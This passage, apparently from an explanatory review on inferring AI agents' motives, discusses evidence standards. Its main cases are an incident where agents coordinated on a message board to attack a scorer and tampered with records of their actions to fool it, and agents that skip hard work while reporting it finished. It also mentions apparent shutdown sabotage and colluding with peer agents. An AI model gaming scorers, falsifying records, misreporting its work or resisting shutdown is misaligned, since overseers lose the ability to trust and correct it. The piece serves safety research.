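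These explanations predict different behaviour in situations that an experimenter could set up.

| What the agent is after | It learns that the scorer checks only the answer | It has no chance of passing, and others ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| A pass for itself | Submits the shortcut answer and stops | Refuses, or stops working |
| Passes for the whole group | Tells the others, then submits | Helps if it expects them to gain |
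| Doing what other agents ask | Carries on while requests keep coming | Helps whether or not they gain |
| A genuine solution to the task | Keeps looking for one | Helps only with genuine solutions |

The agents' written reasons suggest that they had a mixture of aims. In the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some agents hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted access to shared resources. The full report also lists a general inclination to help "peers" as a reason. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

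There is less support for scheming. A schemer would probably hide its conduct from people, but Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with the records of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but discussed the tampering openly in their chains of thought, which they showed little interest in altering. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, these chains of thought may be more candid than most, though they could still leave out some of the agents' motives.

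The incident also shows why the behavioural selection model's omissions matter. Agents that found the message board encountered goals and plans that others had already worked out. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Someone who knew only each agent's goals at the end of training could easily have failed to predict how quickly a shared project would spread.

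The evidence has serious limits. The investigators chose transcripts from agents that had used the message board, so the data can't show how most of the agents in the test would have behaved. The transcripts were also far too long to read in full, so the investigators relied for most of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also the model behind about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could check only part of its work.

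The investigators' biggest limitation was that they couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. They therefore couldn't give it different beliefs and see how its behaviour changed. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models and examine the training data.

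### Seeking apparent success

Agents can care more about how their work looks than about how good it is, even without a grader in mind. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that skip the harder parts of a task, report that they have finished and play down any problems. It calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking. The author suspects that training on tasks that are hard to check has rewarded work that merely looks complete.

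Under this hypothesis, the system pursues the appearance of having done the task well, rather than reward. The hypothesis also assumes that the system is less unified than a reward-seeker. The author thinks that much or most of the behaviour comes from a kludge of habits that did well in training, and doubts that the agents are deliberately sabotaging anything.

The difference should show in how agents respond to new information. Suppose an agent ends its reports with long lists of completed steps because such lists used to score well. If it comes to believe that its reviewer penalises padded lists, a reward-seeker should drop them, whereas an agent with a fixed habit will keep writing them. An agent that wants to look successful but has no particular grader in mind might try to impress the reader in some other way. Researchers could test this by planting documents about reviewers. However,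 the broad definition of Højmark and colleagues counts a monitor or reviewer that the agent represents as a grader, so the hypothesis that an agent seeks reward partly overlaps with the hypothesis that it wants to look successful.

At Hugging Face, the agents put great effort into making a cheat look legitimate, which fits apparent-success-seeking. But they worked out in detail what one particular scorer might check and paid little attention to how their conduct would look to people, which better fits reward-seeking combined with a readiness to help other agents.

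The evidence for apparent-success-seeking is mainly one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks that were unusually long and hard to check. Some of it has simpler explanations. For example, Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, so it may have learned to avoid being cut off. When the researcher asked whether it had done everything, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. A model that consistently aimed to look successful would have less reason to admit this, unless it expected a direct question to lead to a check.

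A Redwood Research author gave a probability of about 70% that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and 45% that it would almost disappear. He expected it to persist where experts disagree and nobody can easily check the work. If the problem became equally rare on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, that would count against the proposed cause.

### How much evidence a motive needs

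Any behaviour fits some motive, as the vacuity problem showed, so researchers need to say what evidence would justify naming one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like failures in AI systems claim more than their methods support. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence establishes how often a model does something in a given setting.
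- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people.
- Causal evidence establishes why the behaviour happens, through interventions and tests of other explanations.

A study doesn't have to work through these in order, and each is enough for some claims, but claims about intentions need causal evidence. For example, one study appeared to show models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism to preserve themselves, but later researchers traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

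In their own experiments, Gupta and colleagues took answers from models that earlier training had made harmful and changed only the automated judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and a judge still marked 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Researchers who find a similar rate after training on more harmful material would need to rule out this effect before attributing the rate to a new motive.

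They also found that probes meant to detect deception often raised false alarms when a model was being openly sarcastic or translating someone else's lie. Such a probe may be detecting words that often accompany deception rather than the model's intention to deceive.

By this standard, the experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to justifying a claim about motive. They changed the models' beliefs about the grader in opposite directions, included an authority that shouldn't matter, tested models with known aims, and considered other explanations for the rise during training. The results are causal evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour in the settings they tested, but they don't establish that the models aim at reward for its own sake. A broader check for side effects of the fine-tuning would strengthen the evidence.

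The Hugging Face investigation provides behavioural evidence and documents one real consequence. Its account of the agents' motives is a well-supported hypothesis, but it falls short of the standard because it wasn't tested with interventions. Redwood's essay is exploratory and openly speculative. Gupta and colleagues accept such work as long as nobody presents it as confirmation. The behavioural selection model is a theory about which motives to expect and provides no evidence that a particular system has any of them.

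A measure can also predict failures without identifying a motive. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 language models on "misaligned motive", capability to cause harm and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. Across models, the product correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate in 400 simulated cases. When they compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57.

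The motive score comes from behaviour such as flattery, seeking power and exploring beyond the assigned task. A model could do these things because it misunderstood its instructions or learned narrow habits. The combined score could still help someone choose the safer of two models. But the correlation doesn't show that the motive score measures motives, and Huang and colleagues built their scenarios from the same list of behaviours they had scored.

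Some people object that demanding strong evidence could delay action against serious risks, as happened with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, reporting and further investigation. OpenAI could see that it had failed to isolate its agents without knowing why they had attacked Hugging Face. But without knowing why, it is harder to choose a remedy beyond better isolation. Accurate information about the scorer might have stopped agents that only wanted to pass, but it would have done much less to stop agents that help with whatever their peers ask.
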